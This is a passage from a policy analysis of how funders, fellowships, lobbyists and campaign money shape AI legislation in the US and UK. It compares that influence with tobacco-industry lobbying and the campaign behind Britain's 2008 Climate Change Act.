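A funder could influence an office through a fellow by telling the fellow what to recommend, or by paying for a programme that tends to attract people who already agree with the funder. Stretton's criticism and Horizon's reply partly fail to address each other, because a programme can attract such people even if its funder never tells fellows what to recommend.

Nobody has published evidence that Horizon or its donors instruct fellows, and the fellowship's structure makes doing so difficult. The host office sets the work, and a fellow caught taking orders from a donor would probably lose the office's trust and a good chance of a permanent job there. Any such instructions should leave traces, such as emails, conditions in grant agreements or complaints from former fellows.

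Fellows can lean toward one view without anyone giving them orders or asking applicants what they believe, because advertising affects who applies. Suppose 30 percent of qualified technologists think catastrophic risk should come first, compared with 80 percent of those in the effective altruism movement. If advertising draws half the applicants from each group and Horizon chooses purely on ability, about 55 percent of its fellows will put catastrophic risk first.

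Horizon recruits partly through the effective altruism movement. The listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship* appears on effectivealtruism.org under "Global catastrophic risks". Horizon's advertisements also appear on a general opportunities site and at Binghamton's careers service.

The 15 fellows in the first class had mixed backgrounds, according to biographies published by Open Philanthropy. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Three of the 15 had worked at research centres concerned with existential or long-term risks, which is probably more than in a random group of engineers and biologists. Another had organised for Data for Black Lives, and one joined a project on equity in government technology. The two who went to Congress came from Nvidia and from a business that helps start-ups sell to the government. The biographies don't show which risks the fellows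 would raise with a senator.

Horizon could answer much of the criticism by surveying applicants anonymously about their policy priorities and publishing the results for all applicants and for those it selected. If the fellows' priorities matched those of the applicants but differed from those of technologists in general, the cause would be recruitment. If the fellows' priorities differed from the applicants', Horizon would need to examine its interviews.

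### Whether fellows change an office's positions

A fellow who shares a funder's views might still have little effect on a legislator with firm views. The theory of legislative subsidy predicts that a fellow will help an office do more of what it already wanted to do, so a sudden rise in AI bills after a fellow arrives would not show that anyone had changed the legislator's mind. Better evidence of persuasion would be a reversal, such as an office that had opposed licensing and began to support it, with memos showing that the fellow's advice came before the change.

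No published study appears to have tested whether Horizon or TechCongress fellows affect legislation. In the closest experiment, by Crowley and colleagues, help from researchers affected what congressional offices drew on in their bills but not whether they introduced any. A fellow might have a similar effect, but the researchers in that experiment helped only for a short time and had no bill to promote, while a fellow stays for a year.

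The fate of licensing gives some indirect evidence of the fellows' influence. A Politico story published after the 2023 investigation, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, reported that the leaders of the House AI task force were sceptical. Representative Ted Lieu wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent, and Representative Jay Obernolte called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" after months of talks with IBM and its allies. The supposed takeover of Washington therefore didn't produce the policy that critics most feared, though it could still have affected particular offices, especially in the Senate, where most of the fellows Politico had highlighted worked.

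Horizon's matching process would make it fairly easy to properly test fellows' influence. Most fellows receive several offers, so they often turn down offices that wanted them. Researchers could compare the bills, letters and hearing questions of the offices that hosted a fellow with those of the offices the fellow turned down, over the two years before and after the placement. Readers who did not know which offices had hosted a fellow would sort each item by whether it concerned catastrophic risk or present harms. If a fellow had no preference between two offers, choosing by coin toss would make the comparison stronger.

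With only fifteen fellows in Congress, researchers could detect only a very large effect. Adding TechCongress's 140 placements would help, and would also let them check whether fellows from programmes with different funders influence their offices in different directions.

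## Funding, disclosure and the balance of voices

A congressional office may know that Horizon pays its fellow but not know who funds Horizon. The same is true of most groups that brief legislators or draft bills on AI risk. A few rich donors supply much of the money in this field, and several have also invested in AI companies.

### The main funders

The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which started the Horizon fellowship. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* lists its main AI policy grants up to 2023. The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm later sponsored SB 1047, received $5.2 million in late 2022. In spring 2023 the think tank RAND received $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million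 before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, and almost all its money came from Open Philanthropy.

Staff at RAND and the Georgetown center do research and also advise legislators. In April 2023 a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, wrote that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional aides, and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the document wasn't final and that funders had no influence on its conclusions.

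Groups that mainly lobby have also drawn on other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has supported Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Future of Life Institute, which received a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, has also funded Encode. Outsiders can seldom tell what share of a group's budget each donor provides, because American tax law lets nonprofits keep donors' names out of their public returns.

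In 2023 Open Philanthropy had close ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 for safety work, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Muehlhauser left the board in 2024, but Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic in 2025.

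Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. That removes the motive of personal gain, but the better Anthropic does, the more there is to give away. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion in September, so even a small early stake would pay for many grants. But a stake in a company doesn't determine what an investor will fund. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic and has paid for groups that want to slow AI development.

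### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, one of the groups that Tallinn's money had supported, began lobbying Congress in June 2023 with four volunteers. In a public appeal for funds, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that by May 2025 it had ten staff and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Its main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, first published in April 2024. The bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI models and created a small government office that could block a model if its audit was inadequate. The Center also suggested changes to three other bills that senior members of Congress were drafting, and their offices accepted the changes. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot judge whether the changes improved the bills.

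The Center needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe lists eight funders that turned the Center down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. None offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some had lost faith in politics as a way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding.

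The appeal failed. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and stopped most of its work, according to a notice on its website, apart from a network for young activists and a service that gives confidential feedback on draft laws. The center's *AI Policy Weekly #77* reports that in their last normal week, staff finished estimating what the model bill would cost government and industry. The bill had first appeared more than a year earlier, so an office that considered it then would not have had the estimate.

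The funders may have been right. The Center had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding members amid disagreements about its direction. But eight refusals are weaker evidence than they seem if several of the funders relied on the same gossip. Commenters on the appeal offered other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, suspected that articles like Politico's had made prominent donors nervous about federal lobbying. Another thought that funders with money or friends in AI companies would avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but admitted having no proof.

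Whatever the reason, donors decided whether Congress would keep this source of help, and the offices that used it had no say. Other groups could see what had happened, and a director who depends on the same few funders has reason to drop a proposal those funders dislike before any legislator sees it.

### How much companies spend

The Center's two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress. One advocate counted 299 federal lobbyists working for four technology companies in 2024. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) uses official filings for the second quarter of 2026 to count 324 lobbyists working for six companies: Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Alphabet had 111 and Meta 86. Comparing the two counts doesn't measure growth, because they cover different numbers of companies and different lengths of time.

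Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying that quarter, more than the Center for AI Policy needed for a year. Meta spent $5.9 million in the next quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), which equals the Center's annual budget every 25 days.

Much of this lobbying is about child safety, competition, tax or privacy. Filings that mention AI give a better idea of the scale of AI lobbying, though they count a lobbyist who raises AI once the same as one who works on nothing else. Sludge (2026) reports that 6,110 lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. In 2023, corporations and allied trade groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI, according to Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024).

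Lobbying totals also need to be read with care. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. Double counting may explain the gap, because outside lobbying firms file their own reports and a company's report should already include what it pays them.

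### Counting meetings in Britain

British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations. lgonza and a co-author, whose links to ControlAI make them interested parties, went through the lists from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found 530 meetings about AI. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, about five a week. Industry had 8.7 meetings there for every non-industry meeting. Google and DeepMind had 37, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups together. ControlAI had none at that department and about one elsewhere in government.

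The two categories don't add up to the department's 314 meetings. Industry had about 244, or 8.7 times the other category's 28, so at least 42 must belong in neither category. The imbalance would be large even if all 42 were with critics of the industry.

As lgonza and the co-author acknowledge, these 530 meetings should not be compared directly with ControlAI's 160 or so with parliamentarians. Ministers run departments and can change policy themselves, whereas most of the people ControlAI briefed were backbenchers, who can mainly speak, vote and propose amendments. Backbench MPs, unlike ministers, don't have to publish their meetings, so nobody knows how often companies briefed the same people. A minister may also meet a company to discuss a new data centre without discussing regulation.

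### Whether advocacy groups restore the balance

Supporters of safety groups argue that legislators would otherwise hear about AI mostly from the companies that sell it. The American and British figures both support this. Numbers also matter because, as Hall and Miler's clean-air study suggests, legislators put more work into an issue when their allies contact them more often.

But companies don't all want the same thing. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes OpenAI lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, and Anthropic has given at least $20 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is no longer true. Lobbying reports wouldn't reveal these differences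 between companies because, as *AI Lobby Expands* points out, American forms show that an organisation tried to influence AI policy but not in which direction.

To judge a clause, a legislator's office needs at least one competent person to tell it what whoever supplied the information left out. A small group can do that, even if the other side has more lobbyists. Safety groups provide this check on AI companies, but a debate between the two may include nobody who speaks for a tenant wrongly rejected by a screening program or a worker whose employer uses AI to set shifts.

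### Whether they narrow the debate

Some researchers think safety groups make that omission worse. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico in 2023 that Congress has little attention to spare for technology and may legislate on AI only once. If so, debating extinction risk leaves Congress less time for present harms. He also thought a network of think tanks with a common funder could steer members of Congress without them noticing the network's conflicts of interest.

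RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. Open Philanthropy said that many of the groups it funds don't share its worries about catastrophe. Some later evidence supports these claims. Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, also works on present harms, and Economic Security California, another sponsor, works on corporate power.

Safety advocates also disagree among themselves. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. An office that heard both sides would get conflicting advice about Anthropic. But both sides believe advanced AI could be catastrophic, and neither would tell the office to work on biased hiring software first. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) treats AI safety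 and AI ethics as separate camps, so an office that wants to hear about present harms has to look beyond the safety groups.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about future AI risks displace concern about present ones. They ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI threatening humanity. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which is evidence against displacement among the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators' offices, where staff time is scarce and an aide who worries about both problems may have time to work on only one. A record of what the office had planned to work on would show whether one was displacing the other.

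### What the law reveals

None of the main disclosure systems would give an office a full account of who helped with a bill and who paid for that help.

| System | What it shows | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying reports | Clients, lobbyists, subjects, spending and the chambers contacted | Unpaid advisers, occasional lobbyists, written answers to specific questions, drafts |
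| US nonprofit tax returns | Income, spending and, for charities, lobbying costs | Donors' names, and advice that qualifies as research or technical assistance |
| California lobbying reports | Employers, lobbyists, payments and the bills lobbied on | The wording supplied, and the names of staff who write but don't meet officials |
| UK lobbying register and ministers' meeting lists | Consultants' clients, and who met ministers | Briefings of backbenchers, and in-house staff who don't meet ministers |
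| EU Transparency Register | Budgets, staff, subjects and, for non-commercial groups, large donors | The text of the amendments a group supplied |

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a person generally counts as a lobbyist only if a client or employer pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their time for that client over three months. An engineer who spends one day in ten explaining models to aides doesn't meet the time threshold. The Act also excludes written answers to an official's request for specific information. If an aide asks a group how a computing threshold would work, the group's written reply need not count as a lobbying contact, even though it may influence the bill more than meetings would.

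A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can offer its donors a tax deduction but must limit its lobbying. Most can choose to have the limit set by a formula, which allows 20 percent of the first $500,000 of spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent after that, with lobbying capped at $1 million a year. Under this formula, a charity the size of the Center for AI Policy could spend about $230,000 a year on lobbying. The Center was a 501(c)(4) organisation, which can lobby without limit but can't offer the deduction. Many groups run one organisation of each type, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund.

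A charity can give two kinds of help without using up its lobbying allowance. The first is nonpartisan research, which may recommend a policy as long as it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own view. The second is technical advice requested in writing by a legislative committee or other official body, not by a single member. The charity must make its answer available to every member of that body. If it privately drafts a bill for one senator who phoned to ask, it generally can't use this exception, and the cost counts as lobbying.

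California's reports are more useful than the federal ones because they list the bills that each employer lobbied on. Readers can combine them with committee analyses, which name a bill's sponsor. Britain's register covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for clients. ControlAI uses its own staff and mostly briefs backbenchers, so it would not appear on the register even if it briefed every MP.

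The European Union comes closest to requiring these groups to disclose who funds them. Non-commercial groups on its register must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget. Members of the European Parliament who lead work on a law must also list the outsiders who gave them input, but neither rule requires anyone to disclose who supplied which wording.

### Campaign money on both sides

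Donors concerned with AI spent heavily in the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and federal preemption. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

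Gage, using a tracker based on federal filings, reports spending of $27.9 million for the side that favours light regulation and $44.4 million for safety groups and populist critics of AI combined. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Either way, the side with far fewer lobbyists appears to have spent more on congressional elections. These totals exclude state races, in which Leading the Future was also active.

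Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit tied to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. The condition keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of campaigns, but the donation can still free up other money for them. If an organisation had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on policy work and Anthropic pays for that work instead, the organisation can move the $10 million to elections.

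The biggest contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had introduced the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for regulation. In the general election, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Legislators can still be wary of this money without believing that it decides elections, because anyone thinking of introducing a similar bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars in spending for and against them in their next primary.

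Some of the people who advise offices also have ties to this money. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also helps lead Public First and has spoken to CNBC about the network's aims. An office may therefore get an analysis of a preemption clause from one of Carson's organisations while another decides whether to spend money on the member's race. There is no public evidence that Americans for Responsible Innovation makes its help depend on votes, or that Public First rewards offices for taking advice. The connection can still matter without an offer or a threat, because an aide who thinks the analysis is wrong may hesitate to say so if the member faces a difficult primary.

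Legislative subsidy starts to look like the exchange model when the group helping legislators also backs candidates. The Center for AI Policy did both on a small scale, endorsing two candidates for Congress who had pledged to promote AI safety. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI companies in language that Green-Lowe says echoed the Center's candidate survey. Kean may simply have agreed with the Center, but the endorsement makes that harder for an outsider to tell.

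The same concern applies to companies. In September OpenAI was urging Congress to pass safety rules while its president was a major donor to a network that wanted light ones. An office that heard from OpenAI's lobbyists could fairly have asked which position the company would defend once a bill had a real chance of passing.

### What an office should require

An office can ask for more disclosure than the law requires, because it decides whose help to accept. Before it uses a group's draft or relies on its analysis, it should get a short written statement of who funds the group. The European threshold is a sensible starting point, so the statement would name every donor who provided more than a tenth of the group's budget in the past three years and give the percentage. If the money came through another nonprofit or a donor-advised fund, the group should name the original donor or say that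 it doesn't know who that is.

The statement should also cover any shares, jobs or close family ties that connect the group's leaders and main donors to AI companies. It should list affiliated organisations, including any that spend on elections, and say whether they share leaders, staff or donors with the group. If an affiliate has supported or opposed the member, or plans to, someone who doesn't work on the member's campaign should judge the group's advice.

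The office needs to know who wrote a draft bill, which companies or other groups commented on it and which other legislators have received it. The group should keep each version it sends so that staff can later trace a clause to its source. Companies and trade associations should answer the same questions, and their most useful answer will often be how the draft would affect their own costs and their competitors'.

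Some donors have good reasons for privacy, such as fear of harassment, and a small group may lose money if it names them. An office can accept a description instead of a name, such as "a founder of an AI company, 40 percent of the budget", since that reveals the possible conflict. If a group refuses to give one, staff can still use a clause they have checked themselves, but they shouldn't cite the group to colleagues as an independent expert.

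## Tobacco and climate: two earlier records of outside help

A supplier's written statement about its funding helps an office only if it is honest. Tobacco companies spent decades giving American legislators research, witnesses and draft bills while hiding what their own scientists knew about smoking. In the 1990s, lawsuits forced them to release millions of pages of internal papers, so researchers can now compare what the companies told officials with what their staff told each other. Environmental groups have left a more open record of their work on climate laws. Both histories go back far enough to show what became of the laws, which is not yet possible with AI.

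### What tobacco companies gave legislators

The tobacco industry funded much of its research through bodies that looked independent. Cigarette companies paid for the Council for Tobacco Research, and their lawyers picked some of its projects partly to find scientists who would make good witnesses in court or before Congress. A legislator who heard such a witness could not easily find out who had chosen the research.

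Tobacco companies also joined government expert groups. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute set up a working group on smoking that included industry representatives. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, quote a federal judge's 2006 finding that the companies used their seats to keep track of the government's plans and to obstruct tests of cigarettes on animals. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine began a study of supposedly safer tobacco products for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, which draws on the internal papers, reports that Philip Morris began working with lawyers and consultants on ways to become involved in the study.

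Tobacco companies offered voluntary promises in place of laws. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work. They promoted the codes anyway, to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. Their programmes to discourage young people from smoking had the same purpose, and either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it.

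Companies recruited other businesses to make opposition look broader. *Hiding in the Shadows* recounts that when Massachusetts proposed making cigarette makers disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris polled the public to learn which other industries would be most useful to bring into the dispute. An aide who counted the objections would have seen separate complaints from several industries instead of one company's campaign.

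This help often succeeded. *The Policy Dystopia Model* sorts the companies' aims into defeating a measure, delaying it, weakening it and making later laws harder to pass. In 1985, for example, the leaders of both houses of one American state's legislature at first supported a cigarette tax, and the lower house passed it, but the senate rejected it after intense industry lobbying. In India, companies blocked a 1994 bill to ban tobacco advertising, and *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* notes that the country did not get a national tobacco law until 2003.

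### Preemption bills

The most lasting policy the tobacco industry promoted was preemption, in which a state law stops towns from passing stricter rules. Health campaigners did well in city councils, where members knew local doctors and restaurant owners, and companies could not send lobbyists to every town. In a 1994 internal presentation, the Philip Morris executive Tina Walls explained that preemption would move the fight to state legislatures, where the company was stronger. Its allies could offer legislators a mild statewide smoking rule that included preemption.

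*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* compares American states at the end of 2001. Those with preemption had fewer local smoking rules and protected fewer indoor workers, and their smokers were less supportive of smoke-free policies. Some of this difference may predate preemption, since a state where few people want smoking rules is more likely to accept it.

Preemption can also do good if the higher law is strong, by guaranteeing everyone a minimum of protection. But *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* points out that states have often adopted tobacco measures only after many of their towns had tried them. If a state bars local rules, its towns can't test measures this way.

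Companies later attached preemption to a measure that health groups wanted. In the 2010s, campaigners pressed states to raise the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. *Adoption of Tobacco 21*, a study of ten states, cites an advocate who said that Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, decided in 2018 to stop opposing the change. The study found that industry support ranged from sending letters to reportedly drafting the bills. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* found that seven of the new age laws introduced or expanded preemption, raising the number of states with it from 19 to 26. The count doesn't show who wrote each clause, but a legislator who checked only the age limit would have missed the part most useful to the companies.

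### The bargain behind the 2009 tobacco law

In 2000 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes, so only Congress could grant that authority. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, negotiated with Philip Morris over a bill that both could support. The group's president, Matthew Myers, had taken part in talks with the industry in 1997 over a national legal settlement, which Congress did not adopt. A version of the new bill reached Congress in 2004, and a later one became law in June 2009.

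Health groups got much of what they wanted. The FDA can now set standards for tobacco products, reduce their nicotine and restrict their marketing. States recovered the power to regulate cigarette advertising. In return, the law forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. It exempts menthol from a ban on flavours, lets companies keep selling products on the market by February 2007 without new approval, and stops states from setting their own product standards. It also reserves three of the 12 seats on the FDA's tobacco advisory committee for non-voting industry representatives.

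Glantz and colleagues thought the deal conceded too much. They are long-standing opponents of the industry, and Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case against it, but they support their view with two earlier deals. In 1965 Congress required warnings on cigarette packs and, in exchange, barred states and towns from controlling cigarette advertising. Congress later renewed the bar, which lasted until 2009. The warnings also gave companies a defence when smokers sued. In 1970 health advocates helped remove cigarette advertisements from television and radio, but this ended a rule requiring broadcasters to run free anti-smoking messages, which Glantz and colleagues say had affected people more than the advertisements did.

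They also criticise the health groups for not reopening the deal when the balance of power changed. Negotiators had settled the main terms when Republicans seemed likely to control Washington for years. By 2009 Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and an appeals court had just upheld the ruling that the companies had deceived the public. The Senate passed the bill by 79 votes to 17, which suggests that a stricter bill could have passed, though some senators may have voted for this one only because Philip Morris did not object.

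Congressional committees examined the text of the bargain for years, and rival cigarette makers attacked it for protecting the market leader. Whatever rivals think of public health, they are useful critics because they know which clauses will reduce their sales.

The law's results are mixed. Fifteen years after it passed, lawsuits were still keeping its graphic warnings off American cigarette packs. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the government withdrew it in January 2025. By then, states had done more about menthol than the FDA had with its new authority, because the law left them free to prohibit sales. Massachusetts and California banned flavoured tobacco, including menthol, and in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a similar ban in Los Angeles County. An office reading a preemption clause should therefore look as carefully at the powers states keep as at those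 they lose.

### Drafting help abroad and the Philippine inquiry

Since 2006 Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York, has paid for a large programme to reduce smoking in poorer countries. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids is one of the organisations that carry it out, and its lawyers comment on draft laws and help governments defend them. When Philip Morris used an investment treaty to challenge Uruguay's large health warnings, Bloomberg's foundation helped pay for the defence. An arbitration tribunal rejected the company's claims in 2016. This is close to the least objectionable form such help can take, because Uruguay chose the policy itself and arbitrators unconnected with either funder reviewed it.

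In 2021 a committee of the Philippine House of Representatives investigated grants to the country's Food and Drug Administration, which was writing rules for e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. Officials confirmed that the agency had taken money from The Union, an international lung-health organisation that Bloomberg's programme supports, but denied that the money had influenced the rules. Deogracias Savellano, one of the legislators who had asked for the inquiry, represented Ilocos Sur, a tobacco-growing province.

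Savellano's question was reasonable despite his local interest, because a regulator had accepted money from an organisation with firm views on rules the regulator was writing. Those rules could still have been good for public health. In 2022 a new law moved most regulation of these products to the trade department and lowered the minimum age for buying them from 21 to 18. The industry's supporters might have won anyway, but the grants gave them an argument unrelated to the products' safety.

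### Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, an international treaty, requires governments to treat help from the tobacco industry differently from help from anyone else. Under Article 5.3, which *Tobacco industry accountability* reproduces, they must protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The treaty came into force in 2005, and its members agreed on guidelines for the article in 2008. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

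The guidelines contain eight recommendations and 34 more detailed ones (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022, *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*). Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when necessary, and in public where possible. They should also keep industry employees off bodies that make health policy, and reject tobacco laws that the industry has drafted or helped to draft. Glantz and colleagues argue that the industry seats on the FDA's advisory committee would break these rules if the treaty applied to the United States.

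Cigarettes kill people when used as intended, and a policy that gets people to stop smoking reduces sales. A tobacco company therefore cannot want the policy to work, which is one reason to single out the industry and doubt its help. Another is its record of deceiving governments. A health charity can also be wrong or biased, but it doesn't lose money when people stop smoking. Article 5.3 doesn't cover grants from health foundations, so it gave the Philippine agency no guidance on whether to accept them.

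The evidence that Article 5.3 works is encouraging but thin. *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* reports that expert missions found it had helped many countries restrict the industry's efforts. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* found that no country had fully applied the recommended measures, and Bialous (2019) concluded in *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour* that companies were still interfering. In India, 19 states had adopted policies under the article by 2023. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 17 of them in *Implementing the World Health Organization* and found that implementation remained "far from desired".

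*SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dorotheo, 2015) scored seven Southeast Asian countries. The industry had more influence on policy where officials had more unnecessary contact with it. This doesn't show that cutting contact reduces influence, because the sample is small and a government that already sympathises with the industry will probably both meet it more and do more of what it asks. The scores also came from correspondents of a tobacco-control alliance, who had reason to notice interference.

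### From a two-page draft to the UK Climate Change Act

The British climate law began with a draft by the advocacy group Friends of the Earth. Two of its campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, discussed the idea in late 2004. Worthington had noticed that British emissions, which fell in the 1990s as gas replaced coal, had stopped falling despite a series of government strategies. A distant target also allowed ministers to put off action, so she wanted legal limits on emissions all the way to 2050.

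Williams wrote a two-page bill that would cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3 percent a year and reduce ministers' pay if they repeatedly missed that target. Three MPs from different parties introduced it in April 2005. The group left out how the government should make the cuts, and took no position on nuclear power in the campaign, so that supporters would not disagree over methods. *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, gives the fullest account of what followed. Childs helped run the campaign, but the study also uses interviews with politicians and officials.

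Friends of the Earth called the campaign the Big Ask and closed much of its other work to pay for it. Supporters sent MPs postcards, and about 200 from one constituency were usually enough to get its MP to sign a parliamentary petition for the bill. By autumn 2006, 412 of the 646 MPs had signed. lgonza and a co-author, who compare ControlAI's campaign with this one, note that signing such a petition commits an MP to little.

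Competition between the parties turned those signatures into a government bill. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to show that his party had changed, and in September 2006 he publicly backed a climate law. David Miliband, the Labour environment secretary, had doubted the need for one, but said privately that Labour could not be the only party opposing it. Within six weeks he announced that the government would legislate.

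Worthington had by then left Friends of the Earth for a power company, which had lent her to Miliband's department to work on public awareness. Worthington (2011) said in a talk that officials moved her to a team of about eight people preparing the bill after they learned who had written the original proposal. Miliband expected to change jobs soon and gave them three months, though government lawyers had asked for at least six.

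The Treasury and the business department opposed the bill because they thought that acting alone would make British companies less competitive. But the Treasury had only one or two people working on the subject. Worthington recalled that the team could "outwit them a little bit by moving quickly", since critics with so little time argued about the principle and left most clauses alone. They were in the same position as an aide who receives a long draft the day before a vote.

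Parliament had more time, because ministers published the draft in March 2007 and the Commons did not hold its final vote until October 2008. A committee of MPs and peers examined the draft in between.

| | Friends of the Earth's draft, 2005 | Government's draft, 2007 | Act, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 2050 | About 80 percent, by the group's estimate | 60 percent | 80 percent |
| Binding limits | Every year | Every five years | Every five years, with non-binding annual ranges |
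| Independent advisers | None | Committee on Climate Change | Committee on Climate Change |
| Penalty for ministers | Lower pay after repeated failure | None | None |

Friends of the Earth's arithmetic was slightly off. Cutting emissions by 3 percent a year for the 45 years to 2050 reduces them by about 75 percent, not 80. The final target was better supported, because ministers adopted it after the new committee had studied the question and recommended it.

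Ministers rejected binding annual targets, which Miliband called "silly" because one cold winter could break them. Worthington agreed with him and thought her former employer was fighting over the wrong point. Her case shows that someone from an advocacy group can use their own judgement once inside government, though she still shared the group's main aim.

Friends of the Earth's own history, *The Big Ask*, counts all three of the group's major demands as won, including the demand to count emissions from international aviation and shipping. But the annual limits never became binding. The Act also left out aviation and shipping at first and gave ministers until the end of 2012 to include them or explain why not. Those emissions did not formally enter the Act's five-year limits, called carbon budgets, until the budget for 2033 to 2037.

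### How the Act has fared

The Commons approved the bill by 463 votes to three. By 2025 British emissions were 50 percent below their 1990 level, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). The country met its first three carbon budgets and is on course for the fourth, but credible plans cover only 44 percent of the further cuts needed for its 2030 target under the Paris climate agreement.

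It is harder to say how much of this the Act caused. Electricity supply accounts for almost half the fall since 2008, and other policies and market prices also pushed coal out. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) compared Britain with Germany and concluded that the Act had made a significant difference. But Germany was also closing its nuclear power stations, so the comparison cannot isolate the Act's effect. Worthington's own, more modest verdict in 2011 was that the Act had mainly made the government take climate change more seriously.

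Support for the Act later divided along party lines. *The Political Sustainability of the 2008 Climate Change Act* questioned whether public concern would keep governments to their targets, because the attention that helped pass the law would fade and voters cared a good deal about energy costs. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act, and their *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) blames it for higher bills and the loss of industry. Ward (2025) disputed the party leader's case in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. The former Conservative prime minister Theresa May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*).

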